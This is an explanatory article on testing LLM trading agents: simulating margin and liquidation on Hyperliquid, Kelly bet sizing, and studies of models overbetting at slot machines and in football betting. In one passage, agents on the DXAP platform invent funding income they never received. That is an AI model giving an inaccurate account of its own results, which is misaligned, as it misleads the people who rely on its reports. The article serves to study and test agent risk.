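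In TradeArena, agents state what share of the account they want in each asset, and a risk check cuts any position that exceeds its limits. The software saves both the request and the approved position, so a tester can see what the agent would have done without the check.

Xue had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, make 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. In weeks when the risk check intervened, the models requested positions totaling, on average, between 128% and 147% of the account. In a separate test with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 at one point requested positions worth 160% of the account in Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically. The risk check cut them to 9.5%.

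These requests exceed what a cash account could pay for, but that does not prove they were deliberate attempts to borrow. A model may have set each weight according to its confidence in the asset without checking that the weights added up to 100%. The distinction may not matter much to a deployer, since a broker that offers margin would execute the order either way.

The models also changed their requests after the risk check intervened. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average request fell from 128% of the account to 80% in the next decision, and Claude's fell from 146% to 128%. When Xue gave three models a false report of severe risk violations, all three reduced their positions, and two earned less than they had with accurate reports. Messages about the account evidently influence how much an agent bets, so a margin call may do so too.

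If an agent does well with the risk check on, that result applies to the agent and the check together, not to the agent deployed without it. TradeArena can run the same agent with and without the check. In the five-year test of the rule-based agent, switching the check off increased the maximum drawdown from 36.6% to 51%.

### Benchmarks that put risk first

Zichen Chen and co-authors argued in a 2025 position paper, *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, that evaluators should judge financial agents first on their risks and only then on their performance. They say high accuracy and high returns create an illusion of reliability. The weaknesses they emphasise are invented facts, outdated information and prompts manipulated by an attacker. These are real dangers for a trading agent, but none concerns the size of its bets. An agent could get every fact right, use current prices, resist every attack and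 still lose the whole account by taking 20 times leverage before an ordinary 5% fall. A risk-first benchmark for trading would also need to measure leverage and ruin.

Margin and liquidation can be simulated. M3FT, a training environment from November 2026, includes both. Training in such an environment exposes an agent to forced selling, but a developer using it for a safety verdict still has to compare its margin rules with those of the broker or exchange where the agent will trade.

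## Simulating a margin account correctly

A developer simulating a margin account can derive a position's liquidation price in a few lines and check it against the price a real exchange calculated for one of Claude's trades.

### One position with its own margin

Suppose a trader buys q units of a coin at price P₀ with leverage L. The position costs qP₀, of which the trader puts up qP₀/L. Assume this money is isolated margin, meaning it supports only this position.

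When the price moves to P, the position gains or loses q(P − P₀). The trader's remaining money, or equity, is then:

equity = qP₀/L + q(P − P₀)

The maintenance margin is a fraction m of the position's current value, or mqP. Liquidation starts when the equity has fallen to that amount:

qP₀/L + q(P − P₀) = mqP

Every term contains q, so it cancels. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(1 − m) = P₀(1 − 1/L), and therefore:

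P_liq = P₀(1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

The numerator, P₀(1 − 1/L), is the bankruptcy price, at which the trader's money is gone. Dividing by 1 − m raises the price a little, so the exchange closes the position while some money is left. For the earlier trader with 10 times leverage, the formula gives 90/0.99, or $90.91. For a short position, both minus signs become plus signs.

On Hyperliquid, m depends on the coin and not on the leverage the agent chose. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* page gives it as half the initial margin required at the coin's maximum leverage, or 1/(2 × maximum leverage). That is 1.25% for a coin with a maximum leverage of 40 and 16.7% for one with a maximum of 3.

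Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, the exchange checks leverage only when a trader opens a position. If the position loses money, the margin shrinks and leverage rises, reaching 1/m at the liquidation price, where m is the maintenance margin rate. With a 10% rate, a position opened at 5 times leverage has reached 10 times when the exchange closes it, so capping the leverage field of an order does not cap the account's leverage.

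### Several positions sharing one pool

Hyperliquid's default is cross margin, in which all such positions draw on the same money. Liquidation then depends on the whole account:

account value < sum of (maintenance rate × current value) over all positions

The account value includes unrealized gains and losses, so a profitable position can keep a losing one alive. To get a liquidation price for one long position, Hyperliquid rearranges the condition. If V is the account value, M the maintenance margin for all positions together and P the current price, then:

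P_liq = P − (V − M) / (q(1 − m))

The liquidation formula holds only while the account's other positions keep their value. Crypto prices tend to fall together, and when they do, liquidation comes sooner than the formula predicts. The leverage an agent selects doesn't affect when liquidation happens, because a lower setting reserves more of the same pool of collateral.

Pooling matters most for an agent that adds to a losing position. Take an account with $2,000 and a coin with a maximum leverage of 5, so that m is 10%. The agent buys 50 units at $100, and its liquidation price is $66.67. The coin drops to $92, which leaves $1,600 in the account, and the agent buys 30 more units at that price. Its average purchase price falls from $100 to $97, but its liquidation price rises to $80. A further drop of 13% would now trigger liquidation, compared with 27.5% if the agent had not bought more.

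A simulator that calculates the liquidation price only once, when the position opens, hides this danger. Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, could not show it either, because its software did not let the models add to a position or reduce it.

### Checking the formula on Claude's bitcoin order

Claude's order for 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage went through at $108,026, which was $43.50 above the price in its prompt. The margin behind it was $3,349. Hyperliquid's *Margin tiers* page gives bitcoin a maximum leverage of 40 for positions up to $150 million, so m is 1.25%:

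108,026 × 0.95 / 0.9875 = 103,924

The account data showed $103,972.44, about $49 more. The trading fee probably explains the gap. Hyperliquid's *Fees* page lists a basic rate of 0.045% for orders that execute immediately, or about $49 per bitcoin here. If the fee is deducted from the margin, the formula gives $103,973. The same correction gives $3,848.24 for Claude's ether position, compared with the $3,847.62 displayed.

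A match this close also shows which rules applied. If the bitcoin position had shared its margin with the rest of the account, the liquidation price would have been near $93,100. A developer who based m on Claude's leverage of 20 instead of bitcoin's maximum of 40 would have calculated $105,256. Developers can easily catch both mistakes by comparing a few displayed liquidation prices with the simulator's.

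Claude estimated that it would lose $997 if its stop order closed the position at $106,361. Based on the actual purchase price, the loss would have been $1,032, or about $1,092 with fees.

All three figures assume that someone buys at $106,361, which may not happen if bitcoin jumps past the stop with no trades in between. A stop on Hyperliquid only triggers an order to sell once the price crosses it. According to Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)* page, a market order of this kind can execute with up to 10% slippage.

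| Price after the jump | Loss if the simulator sells at the stop | Loss at the price after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| $105,000 | $1,032 | $1,876 |
| $104,000 | $1,032 | $2,496 |
| $103,000 | $1,032 | $3,116 to $3,349 |
| $97,000 | $1,032 | $3,349 |

The table leaves out fees. If the stop order fills at $103,000, Claude keeps $233. But the exchange's liquidation fund may take over the position first, once the price falls below roughly $103,500, and Claude then loses the entire margin. At $97,000 the position has lost $6,836, twice Claude's margin.

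Traders can attach a limit price to a stop so that it won't sell below that price, but then it may not sell at all. In the example on Hyperliquid's *My TP/SL did not execute correctly* page, the price drops from $11 to $9 and an order to sell at $10 stays on the exchange unfilled. The trader still owns the position and may believe it is protected.

On 10 October 2025, nine days before Claude's order, bitcoin fell almost 10% within hours, from $120,000 to $110,000, according to Sentora's *Weekly Key Metrics*. This was a fast slide rather than a jump, so a stop could have executed on the way down if there were buyers. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that there may be none on such a day. A tester who has only hourly prices can't tell a slide from a jump, and should run each test twice, selling at the stop price in one run and at the worst price of the hour in the other.

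### How a 0.4% maintenance rate changes the verdict

The DXAP platform, whose leveraged agents traded mostly in simulated accounts, used real prices from Hyperliquid but simpler rules. Its paper-trading engine applied a maintenance rate of 0.4% to every coin, executed orders without slippage and charged no funding payments. Barton and colleagues, who built the platform, describe the 0.4% rate as a placeholder and say it made the simulator liquidate positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange.

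The formula shows where that is true. The table shows how far the price must fall to liquidate a long position with 5 times leverage and isolated margin.

| Coin's maximum leverage | Hyperliquid's maintenance rate | Fall under Hyperliquid's rules | Fall at a 0.4% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.25% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 11.1% | 19.7% |

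On bitcoin, the shortcut hardly matters at this leverage. On a coin with a maximum leverage of 5, usually a smaller and more volatile one, the simulated position survives a fall 1.8 times as deep as the real one would. The ratio is about the same whenever an agent takes the most leverage a coin allows, so the error is largest for the agents a safety test is supposed to catch.

Suppose an agent puts $1,000 behind a $5,000 position in the coin with a maximum leverage of 5. The price falls from $100 to $85 and then climbs to $105. Under Hyperliquid's rules, liquidation starts at $88.89 and leaves the agent with at most $444, a loss of at least 56%. In a simulator that uses a 0.4% maintenance margin rate, the position stays open and the agent ends with $1,250, a gain of 25%.

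The account in the lenient simulator fell as low as $250, so a tester who required it to keep at least half its starting money throughout the run would have failed the agent either way.

A rough calculation shows how often the two simulators would disagree. If the logarithm of the price moves randomly with no trend, the chance that it touches a given lower level within h hours is about:

2 × Φ(−d / (σ√h))

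Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the hourly volatility and d is the distance to the liquidation price, −ln(P_liq/P₀). *Dynamic Collateral Control for Permissionless Spot Perpetual Basis Trading* (Krestenko, Butov and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version that includes a trend to decide how much margin a short position needs. In the most volatile sixth of DXAP's closed positions, hourly volatility was about 1.75%. At that volatility, a position with 5 times leverage on the coin whose maximum leverage is 5 times has a 17% chance of liquidation within a day under Hyperliquid's rules, but a 1.1% chance at the 0.4% maintenance margin rate.

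Real crypto prices make extreme moves more often than this formula assumes, which probably raises the smaller number more than the larger one. Still, an engine that understates the chance of liquidation by even a factor of five could pass an agent that should clearly fail.

### When liquidation starts and how much it closes

Besides setting maintenance rates, the developer has to make several other choices, each of which can also hide a dangerous habit. The first is which price triggers liquidation. Hyperliquid's *Robust price indices* page defines a "mark price" as the median of three estimates that draw on Hyperliquid's own orders and on prices at other exchanges. A simulator that uses the last trade price instead will liquidate an account because of one odd trade that the real exchange would have ignored.

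The mark price triggers both stops and liquidation, so whichever level is closer to the current price takes effect first. On the coin with a maximum leverage of 5 times, an agent using all of it might set its stop 15% below its purchase price. On Hyperliquid that stop is useless, because liquidation starts after a fall of 11.1%. In DXAP's engine the stop works as intended. If a simulator gets the liquidation trigger wrong, its results won't reveal that an agent has made the mistake of placing a stop beyond the liquidation price. A tester can still find these stops by comparing the two prices whenever an agent places an order.

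The simulator should check margin between the agent's decisions as well as when it acts. Hyperliquid updates the mark price about every three seconds, and *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* (Marziano, 2026) reports that the exchange's software examines accounts at the end of every block, the batch in which a blockchain processes transactions. Claude made a decision only every two or three minutes. If the simulator checks margin only at those decisions, a long position can fall below its liquidation price and recover without being liquidated, so the agent isn't penalized for holding a losing position in the hope that it recovers. With hourly or daily data, the simulator should test long positions against the lowest price in each interval and short positions against the highest, and assume that the unfavorable price came before the favorable one.

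A liquidation doesn't always close the whole position. For a position above $100,000, Hyperliquid first tries to sell only 20%. During the next 30 seconds, any further liquidation order for that trader covers a whole position. If the first sale brings the account back above its maintenance margin, the agent keeps the rest of a losing position and has to decide whether to sell it, add margin or wait. If a simulator always closes the whole position, the agent never faces that decision, and testers can't see whether it would respond to a forced sale by buying the coins back.

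A simulator should also include liquidation penalties. Hyperliquid charges no special fee for a liquidation through the market, which it says sets it apart from centralized exchanges. But when equity falls below two thirds of the maintenance margin, its liquidation fund can take over the position and keep the remaining margin. On Claude's bitcoin position, the fund could have kept as much as $535. If the simulator omits these costs, an agent that never sets a stop and relies on the exchange to close its positions may score as well as one that closes its own losing trades.

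### What it costs to keep a position open

Funding payments can make it expensive to keep a position open. On Hyperliquid, holders of a perpetual future pay or receive funding every hour, and the amount depends on the size of the position, not on the margin behind it. Hyperliquid's *Funding* gives a base rate of 0.01% per eight hours, which long holders pay to short holders. The rate rises when the contract trades well above the coin's price, up to a limit of 4% an hour.

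Funding hardly mattered for Claude's trade. At the rates shown in its prompts, it would have come to around $10 over nearly 16 hours. But if bitcoin's price had stayed the same, the base rate alone would have led to liquidation after about four months. At the 4% limit, a 5-times position on a coin with a 10% maintenance rate would be liquidated by the third hourly payment.

An agent that holds a losing position for weeks looks better in a simulator without funding than it would on the exchange. The omission can also distort what agents report. DXAP's engine paid no funding, yet Barton and colleagues found that agents invented funding income.

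Developers who include funding can still get it wrong by a factor of eight, because Hyperliquid's formula produces an eight-hour rate and the exchange charges one eighth of it each hour. Reused code also needs checking. In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) released a futures environment with adjustable leverage, slippage and funding fees. They define the account balance as including funding, but their formula for how the balance changes between steps has no funding term. To test whether the environment applies funding, a developer could open a position, hold the price constant for a simulated day and check the balance.

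### Gaps, new requirements and leftover debt

A simulator without price jumps overstates the performance of agents that take a large position because their stop is close. Claude reasoned this way when it chose a $67,000 position on a $10,000 account and described the risk as about $997. That reasoning is always correct in a simulator where every stop executes at its own price.

Sometimes a position has no stop order at all. In one 48-hour period, an error in DXAP's software left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective order they should have had. Claude's XRP position may also have lacked a stop. Nof1's data lists a long identification number for each of the stop orders on bitcoin and ether, but −1 for the one on XRP, which suggests that this stop existed only in Claude's written plan. Hyperliquid also cancels an attached stop by design if the opening order executes only in part and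 the trader cancels the rest. A tester can delete a stop in some runs without telling the agent and see whether it notices.

Margin requirements can change on Hyperliquid too, as they can at Robinhood. An older guide, also titled *Liquidations*, gives a maintenance rate of 1% for a maximum leverage of 50, and a sample response in Hyperliquid's developer documentation still shows 50 for bitcoin, though the maximum is now 40. The outdated rate would have moved the liquidation price of Claude's order by about $260. Cutting a coin's maximum from 10 to 5 would have a far larger effect, raising the liquidation price of a 5-times position bought at $100 from $84.21 to $88.89. An agent holding that position at $87 would face liquidation at once. In a simulation with fixed requirements, an agent that never keeps spare money does as well as one that keeps some. The developer should save the requirements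 with the date of the test, and raise them during some runs.

The last choice is who owes what remains after a jump. Sepper (2026), in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, defines bad debt as the shortfall when a forced sale gets a price worse than the bankruptcy price:

bad debt = quantity × (bankruptcy price − sale price)

Claude's bankruptcy price was about $102,625 before fees, so a sale at $97,000 would have left a debt of about $3,490. Claude would not have owed this debt on Hyperliquid. MetaMask's *Leverage and liquidation*, a guide for customers who trade there through its wallet, says that traders can lose no more than their margin. The exchange has to cover the debt from other sources, including other traders' profits. Sepper puts the shortfall on Hyperliquid during the crash of 10 October 2025 at $304.5 million.

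A simulated Hyperliquid account can stop at zero, or at the loss of the isolated margin, but a simulated stock account with a margin loan must be able to fall below zero. When almost all the margin is gone and someone else will bear any further loss, a sensible agent has reason to hold on, because its owner has little left to lose and the position might recover. An agent that learned to do this on Hyperliquid and then did it with a stockbroker's loan could leave its owner in debt.

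## Letting the agent choose how much to stake

An agent can ruin an account without borrowing if it bets too much of the money at once. This can happen even when the odds favour the agent, so good forecasts alone do not prevent ruin.

### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent with $1,000 can bet repeatedly on an event that happens 55% of the time. Each $1 staked wins or loses $1, so it earns 10 cents on average. The agent maximises the average amount it ends up with by staking everything every time, but it then has a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten rounds.

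Thorp (2011) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that a gambler who has found a favourable bet still has to decide how much to stake. The usual answer goes back to Kelly (1956), who calculated in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* how fast a gambler with inside information can make money grow.

Let p be the chance of winning, r the profit on each $1 staked if the bet wins, and f the fraction of the balance that the agent stakes each round. A win multiplies the balance by 1 + rf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series the agent wins a share p of its bets, so the logarithm of the balance grows each round by about:

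g(f) = p × ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of this function is zero:

pr / (1 + rf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = p − (1 − p) / r

For the 55% bet at even money, f* is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of the balance. If the formula gives a negative number, the odds are against the agent and it should not bet. The table shows what happens at other stakes. The "typical" agent wins exactly 55 of its first 100 bets.

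| Stake | Typical growth per round | Average growth per round | Typical balance after 100 rounds | Average balance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.38% | +0.5% | $1,455 | $1,647 |
| 10% | +0.50% | +1% | $1,650 | $2,705 |
| 20% | −0.01% | +2% | $986 | $7,245 |
| 40% | −4.4% | +4% | $11 | $50,505 |

At a 40% stake, a win followed by a loss turns $1,000 into $1,400 and then $840. The agent needs at least 61 wins in 100 to come out ahead, which happens about 13% of the time. A few very lucky agents account for nearly all of the $50,505 average.

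Training an agent on average results can teach it to overbet. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses a game in which a fair coin either adds 50% to the player's money or removes 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, but after two rounds only one of the four equally likely outcomes leaves the player ahead. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The agent lost money, though less than a player who stakes everything.

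The Kelly stake is not a safe stake either. It maximises long-run growth, and an agent that keeps betting it has about an even chance of seeing its account halve at some point. If the agent bets only a fraction c of the Kelly stake, the chance is roughly:

chance of ever halving = 0.5^(2/c − 1)

This gives 12.5% for half the Kelly stake and 0.8% for a quarter. So if an agent bets the full Kelly stake on many trades, it would be false to claim that the account has less than a 1% chance of falling below half, even if the agent's forecasts are perfect.

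Forecasts are rarely perfect. If the event actually happens 52% of the time, the Kelly stake is 4%, and an agent that still stakes 10% loses about 0.1% of its money per round. If it staked 5%, its money would still grow. Xia and colleagues note that most trading systems that use the Kelly formula stake only a fraction of the amount it gives, because the formula is so sensitive to errors in the estimated odds.

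### Six models at a losing slot machine

A tester cannot predict from the Kelly formula how a language model will size its bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. A bet won 30% of the time and paid back three times the stake, so the player lost 10 cents per dollar bet on average. The Kelly stake is 0.3 − 0.7/2, or −5%, so the best strategy is to stop at once.

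In half the games every bet was $10. In the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues combined both versions with 32 prompts, made by switching five additions on or off:

- an instruction to set its own target balance
- an instruction to maximise the reward
- a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern
- the size of the payout
- the chance of winning

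That makes 64 conditions, and each model played 50 games in each.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing | Average rounds with $10 bets | Average rounds when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
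| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The models reached bankruptcy in different ways. Gemini often bet heavily from the start, and about two fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet. LLaMA played long games. It started each game with $100 and staked an average total of $570, losing about $60, close to the 10% of stakes that the machine takes.

To detect loss chasing, Lee and colleagues divided each bet by the balance at the time and compared the ratio before and after a loss. After one loss, the ratio rose by 58% on average when models chose their bets and by 10% when they could not. The second figure is pure arithmetic, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90. (Lee and colleagues counted any fall in the ratio as zero, which inflates the 58% but not the 10%, because the ratio can't fall after a loss when the bet is fixed.)

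Arithmetic also explains part of the gap in bankruptcies. A player who bets $10 at a time cannot lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and five of the six models stopped after fewer than six rounds on average. With $10 bets, GPT-4o mini declined to play in 38% of its games and GPT-4.1 mini in 26%. The main experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the bet size from the effect of being able to bet more.

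### Equal maximum bets

Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both versions had the same maximum. In one version, the model had to bet exactly $10, $30, $50 or $70 each round. In the other, it could bet any amount up to that limit. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all five prompt additions switched on and 50 games per combination.

Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was higher at every limit when the models could choose how much to bet, even though their bets were smaller. The difference was 7 percentage points at $10 and 45 at $70. At the $70 limit, Gemini bet an average of $48 when it could choose and $65 when it could not, but with the choice it played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games instead of 20%.

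Gemini's result is the most informative because Gemini played almost every game in both versions. GPT-4o mini played only 36% of its games when the stake was $70, so its low bankruptcy rate at that stake mostly reflects refusals to play. Without the five additions to the prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either version.

A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time:

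| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake up to $70 each round | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake up to $100 each round | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Almost all of the increase came from letting the model choose a new stake each round. Letting it choose only once had little effect, and so did raising the limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting is dangerous because it lets the model choose its stake after a loss, which is the decision where loss chasing happens.

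The experiment supports this, with one qualification. A model that must bet $70 and loses has $30 left, and it can then only stop or stake all of it, so stopping is the obvious choice. A model that can pick a new stake can also continue with $10. Some of the extra bankruptcies may therefore come from the option to continue with small bets, rather than from an urge to win the money back. The distinction matters little for an account, since 16 rounds of moderate bets in a losing game empty it nearly as surely as a few large ones.

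### Agents that set their own targets

A trading agent's owner may well ask it to set a profit target. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this request in a second game, where the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three gambles. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles offered a 10% chance of 9 times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10% on average, so a model that prefers the first takes more risk for no extra expected return.

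Each of the six models played 1,600 games. About 19% of games ended in bankruptcy when the models were not asked to set a target, and about 36% when they were. Telling the models to maximise their reward made no difference. With a target, the models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, and they kept raising the target. They raised it in 25 to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated explicitly. In one game, GPT-4o mini doubled its starting $100 and then announced that it would aim for at least $500.

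The effect ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 0.3 for Gemma, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many of the GPT models' answers hit a length limit before the final decision, so the software had to guess the model's choice. Claude's and Gemini's answers were complete, and their combined bankruptcy rate rose from 34% to 53% when a prompt with a target replaced the plain one.

This second game gives less support to the finding about bet size. With the same maximum, models that could choose how much to invest played longer but did not go bankrupt much more often. The maximum mattered most. With forced investments, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70.

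### How far the slot-machine results carry

The prompt affects these results so strongly that no single bankruptcy rate describes a model. When four of the models could choose their own bets, they went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with the plain prompt and 59% with all five additions. When Lee and colleagues told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best, Gemini's bankruptcy rate at a $70 limit fell from 32% to 2%, while LLaMA's fell only from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in that experiment, with or without the advice.

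All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one may well recognise a slot machine as a losing game and leave. But newer models aren't necessarily more careful with losses. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) offered four OpenAI models a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that would lead to either no loss or a larger one. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. However, these were one-off questions, and the models had no account that could run out of money.

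Letting models choose their own stakes can also be profitable. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models from the Grok, Mistral and Qwen families bet pretend money on questions they were good at judging, and they bet more when they were more likely to be right. None lost money in any of the four rounds, and the average balance grew from 1 million to 6.7 million. Unlike the models that emptied their accounts at the slot machine, these had an edge and a fair idea of its size, though a trading agent can seldom be certain of either.

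People also size bets badly. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) reports an experiment in which 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. The Kelly stake was 20% of the player's balance, yet 28% of the players lost everything and 18 bet their whole balance on a single flip. The average bet was only 15%, so an average can hide bets large enough to ruin a player.

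### A season of football bets

The right answer in the slot-machine game is to leave. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the agent first has to work out whether it has an edge. The agent bets through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, at bookmakers' real odds. It can bet any amount up to its full balance but cannot borrow. It receives decades of results and player statistics, writes its own forecasting software, and gets new data after every matchday. It must place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny is enough.

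The benchmark's reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the new balance divided by the old one. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the final balance divided by the starting one, so a bankrupt agent scores minus infinity and no number of good days can make up for it. For their main results, however, Grady and colleagues report ordinary average returns, here from five runs per model:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
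|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Every model lost money on average, six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only three made a profit. Even the best run nearly ended in a loss. GPT-5.4 staked 8% of its balance on each bet. Its balance rose from £220 to a peak of £496, but it lost ten bets in a row in spring. An £8.64 bet at long odds then returned £86.40. The run finished at about £295, a 34% profit but at least 40% below its peak.

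Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor forecasts, since all five models predicted the matches they bet on less accurately than the bookmakers did. But the size of the bets largely determines how much poor forecasts cost. Because the odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, a bettor with no edge who places 200 bets of 1% of the balance would lose roughly 10% over the season on average. At 10% per bet, the average loss would be about 63%. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and limited its losses by betting pennies on 60% of matchdays, which is close to what the Kelly formula recommends.

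Claude's first matchday in one run shows how a fractional stake limits the loss from a bad forecast. Its software gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. At those odds a winning bet earns £7 per £1, so the full Kelly stake was 0.401 − 0.599/7, or 31.5% of the balance. Claude staked a quarter of that, £17 of its £220. Burnley lost, as did Claude's two smaller bets on the match, and the account fell to £192. Full Kelly stakes on all three bets would have cost about half the account.

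The results come from a single season, so all 25 runs faced the same surprises. The odds were also hard to beat. A person with two years' experience of football models gained 5.1% after a week of preparation, but estimated that the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. Each model finished training after the season ended and might have memorized some results. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow fixed rules instead of using any results they had memorized, and saw no sign of cheating. They did not test newer models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and doing so may be expensive, since a run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs around $2,000.

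### The Kelly function that never ran

In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that takes a probability, the odds and the current balance and returns a quarter of the Kelly stake. But it never used the function to place a bet, because it kept sending commands with formatting errors, about 50 in a row. The account was about 16% above its starting value when a malformed call then placed £251, or 98% of the balance, on Burnley against Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

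A reviewer who read only Kimi's code would have approved its approach to risk. Other runs showed the same gap between code and betting. In seven of the 25, the agent wrote code for the Kelly stake but never ran it when betting, and in nine it had no principled method for sizing its bets.

In Gemini's only profitable run, the software had a subtler error. It calculated stakes from a constant £200 instead of the actual balance. While the account is above £200, this makes the agent more cautious. If the account falls to £50, a 5% stake is still £10, which is 20% of the money. The agent would in effect chase its losses without deciding to. A test in which the account grows would not expose the error.

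### Testing how an agent sizes its bets

A test that fixes the stake cannot show loss chasing or overbetting. With $10 bets, LLaMA looked about as safe as Claude, but when each chose its own bets, LLaMA went bankrupt more than three times as often. Agent Market Arena, which fixes the size of every position, is suitable for comparing forecasts but cannot show these behaviors either. If the agent will decide how much to buy in the live account, it has to do so in the sandbox too, and with the same prompt, since one sentence about setting a target can double the bankruptcy rate.

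The tester should record the stake and the balance just before every order. An agent that follows the Kelly formula at constant odds bets a constant fraction of its balance, so it bets fewer dollars after a loss. An agent that bets more dollars after losing, with no change in the odds or its forecast, is probably chasing the loss. The record should come from the orders the software executed, not from the agent's plan. Comparing those orders with the plan would have exposed Kimi's unused function well before the final bet.

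Part of the test should also offer no edge, such as a period with randomly generated prices. The right stake there is zero or close to it, so an agent that keeps betting shows how much it will pay to keep trading. TraderBench's inactive models would do well in this part, so the test also needs periods in which good bets exist.

Short tests can make loss chasing look like skill. Some players with the 60% coin thought it best to double the stake after each loss. An agent could do the same on the 55% bet, starting with $1,000 and a $10 stake. Each win would then recover all its losses and add $10. Six losses in a row would cost $630 and leave $370, too little for the next stake of $640. Such a streak occurs in about 36% of 100-round tests, and in the rest the agent shows a steady profit.

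A limit on each order is weak protection, as the LLaMA experiment shows. Under a $70 limit, the model went bankrupt in 85% of games while betting $31 on average. Bankruptcies fell to 5% when it had to choose one stake in advance and keep to it. This result comes from one small model in one game, but a developer can easily try the same rule on a trading agent by having it set its position size before the session starts, then rejecting any larger order after that.

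## What agents did when they could borrow

An agent that can borrow can stake more than its whole balance. Three records from 2025 and 2026 show how language models used this ability. They cover a fleet of customer-built agents that traded mostly simulated money, a contest with real money, and a university's test on currency markets.

### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

Users of the DXAP platform build their own agents by setting five sliders from 1 to 5, which control how often the agent trades, how much risk it takes, how large its trades are, how long it holds them and how widely it spreads its money. Users can also write a strategy in plain language. Most agents start with $10,000 of paper money and trade perpetual futures. By August 2026, users had created between 500 and 599 agents, with roughly 100 active at any one time.

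Barton and colleagues sorted the 6,400 positions that closed between 8 June and 24 July into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had varied from hour to hour during the day before the trade.

| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
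| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (most volatile) | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Volatility in the most volatile group was 5.7 times that in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. To keep the money behind each position swinging by the same amount, a trader who uses 5 times leverage in the calmest group would have to cut it to about 0.9 in the most volatile one, which means not borrowing at all. The agents instead tended to take somewhat larger positions in more volatile coins.

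DXAP's simulator liquidates a long position with 5 times leverage when the price falls 19.7%. That fall is about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group and 2.3 times one in the most volatile group. Hardly any positions with the median leverage should therefore have been liquidated in the calmest group, so the roughly seven that were liquidated there probably carried far more leverage. The liquidation rate also peaks in the third group rather than the sixth, so volatility can't be the whole explanation.

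### Most liquidations came from one configuration

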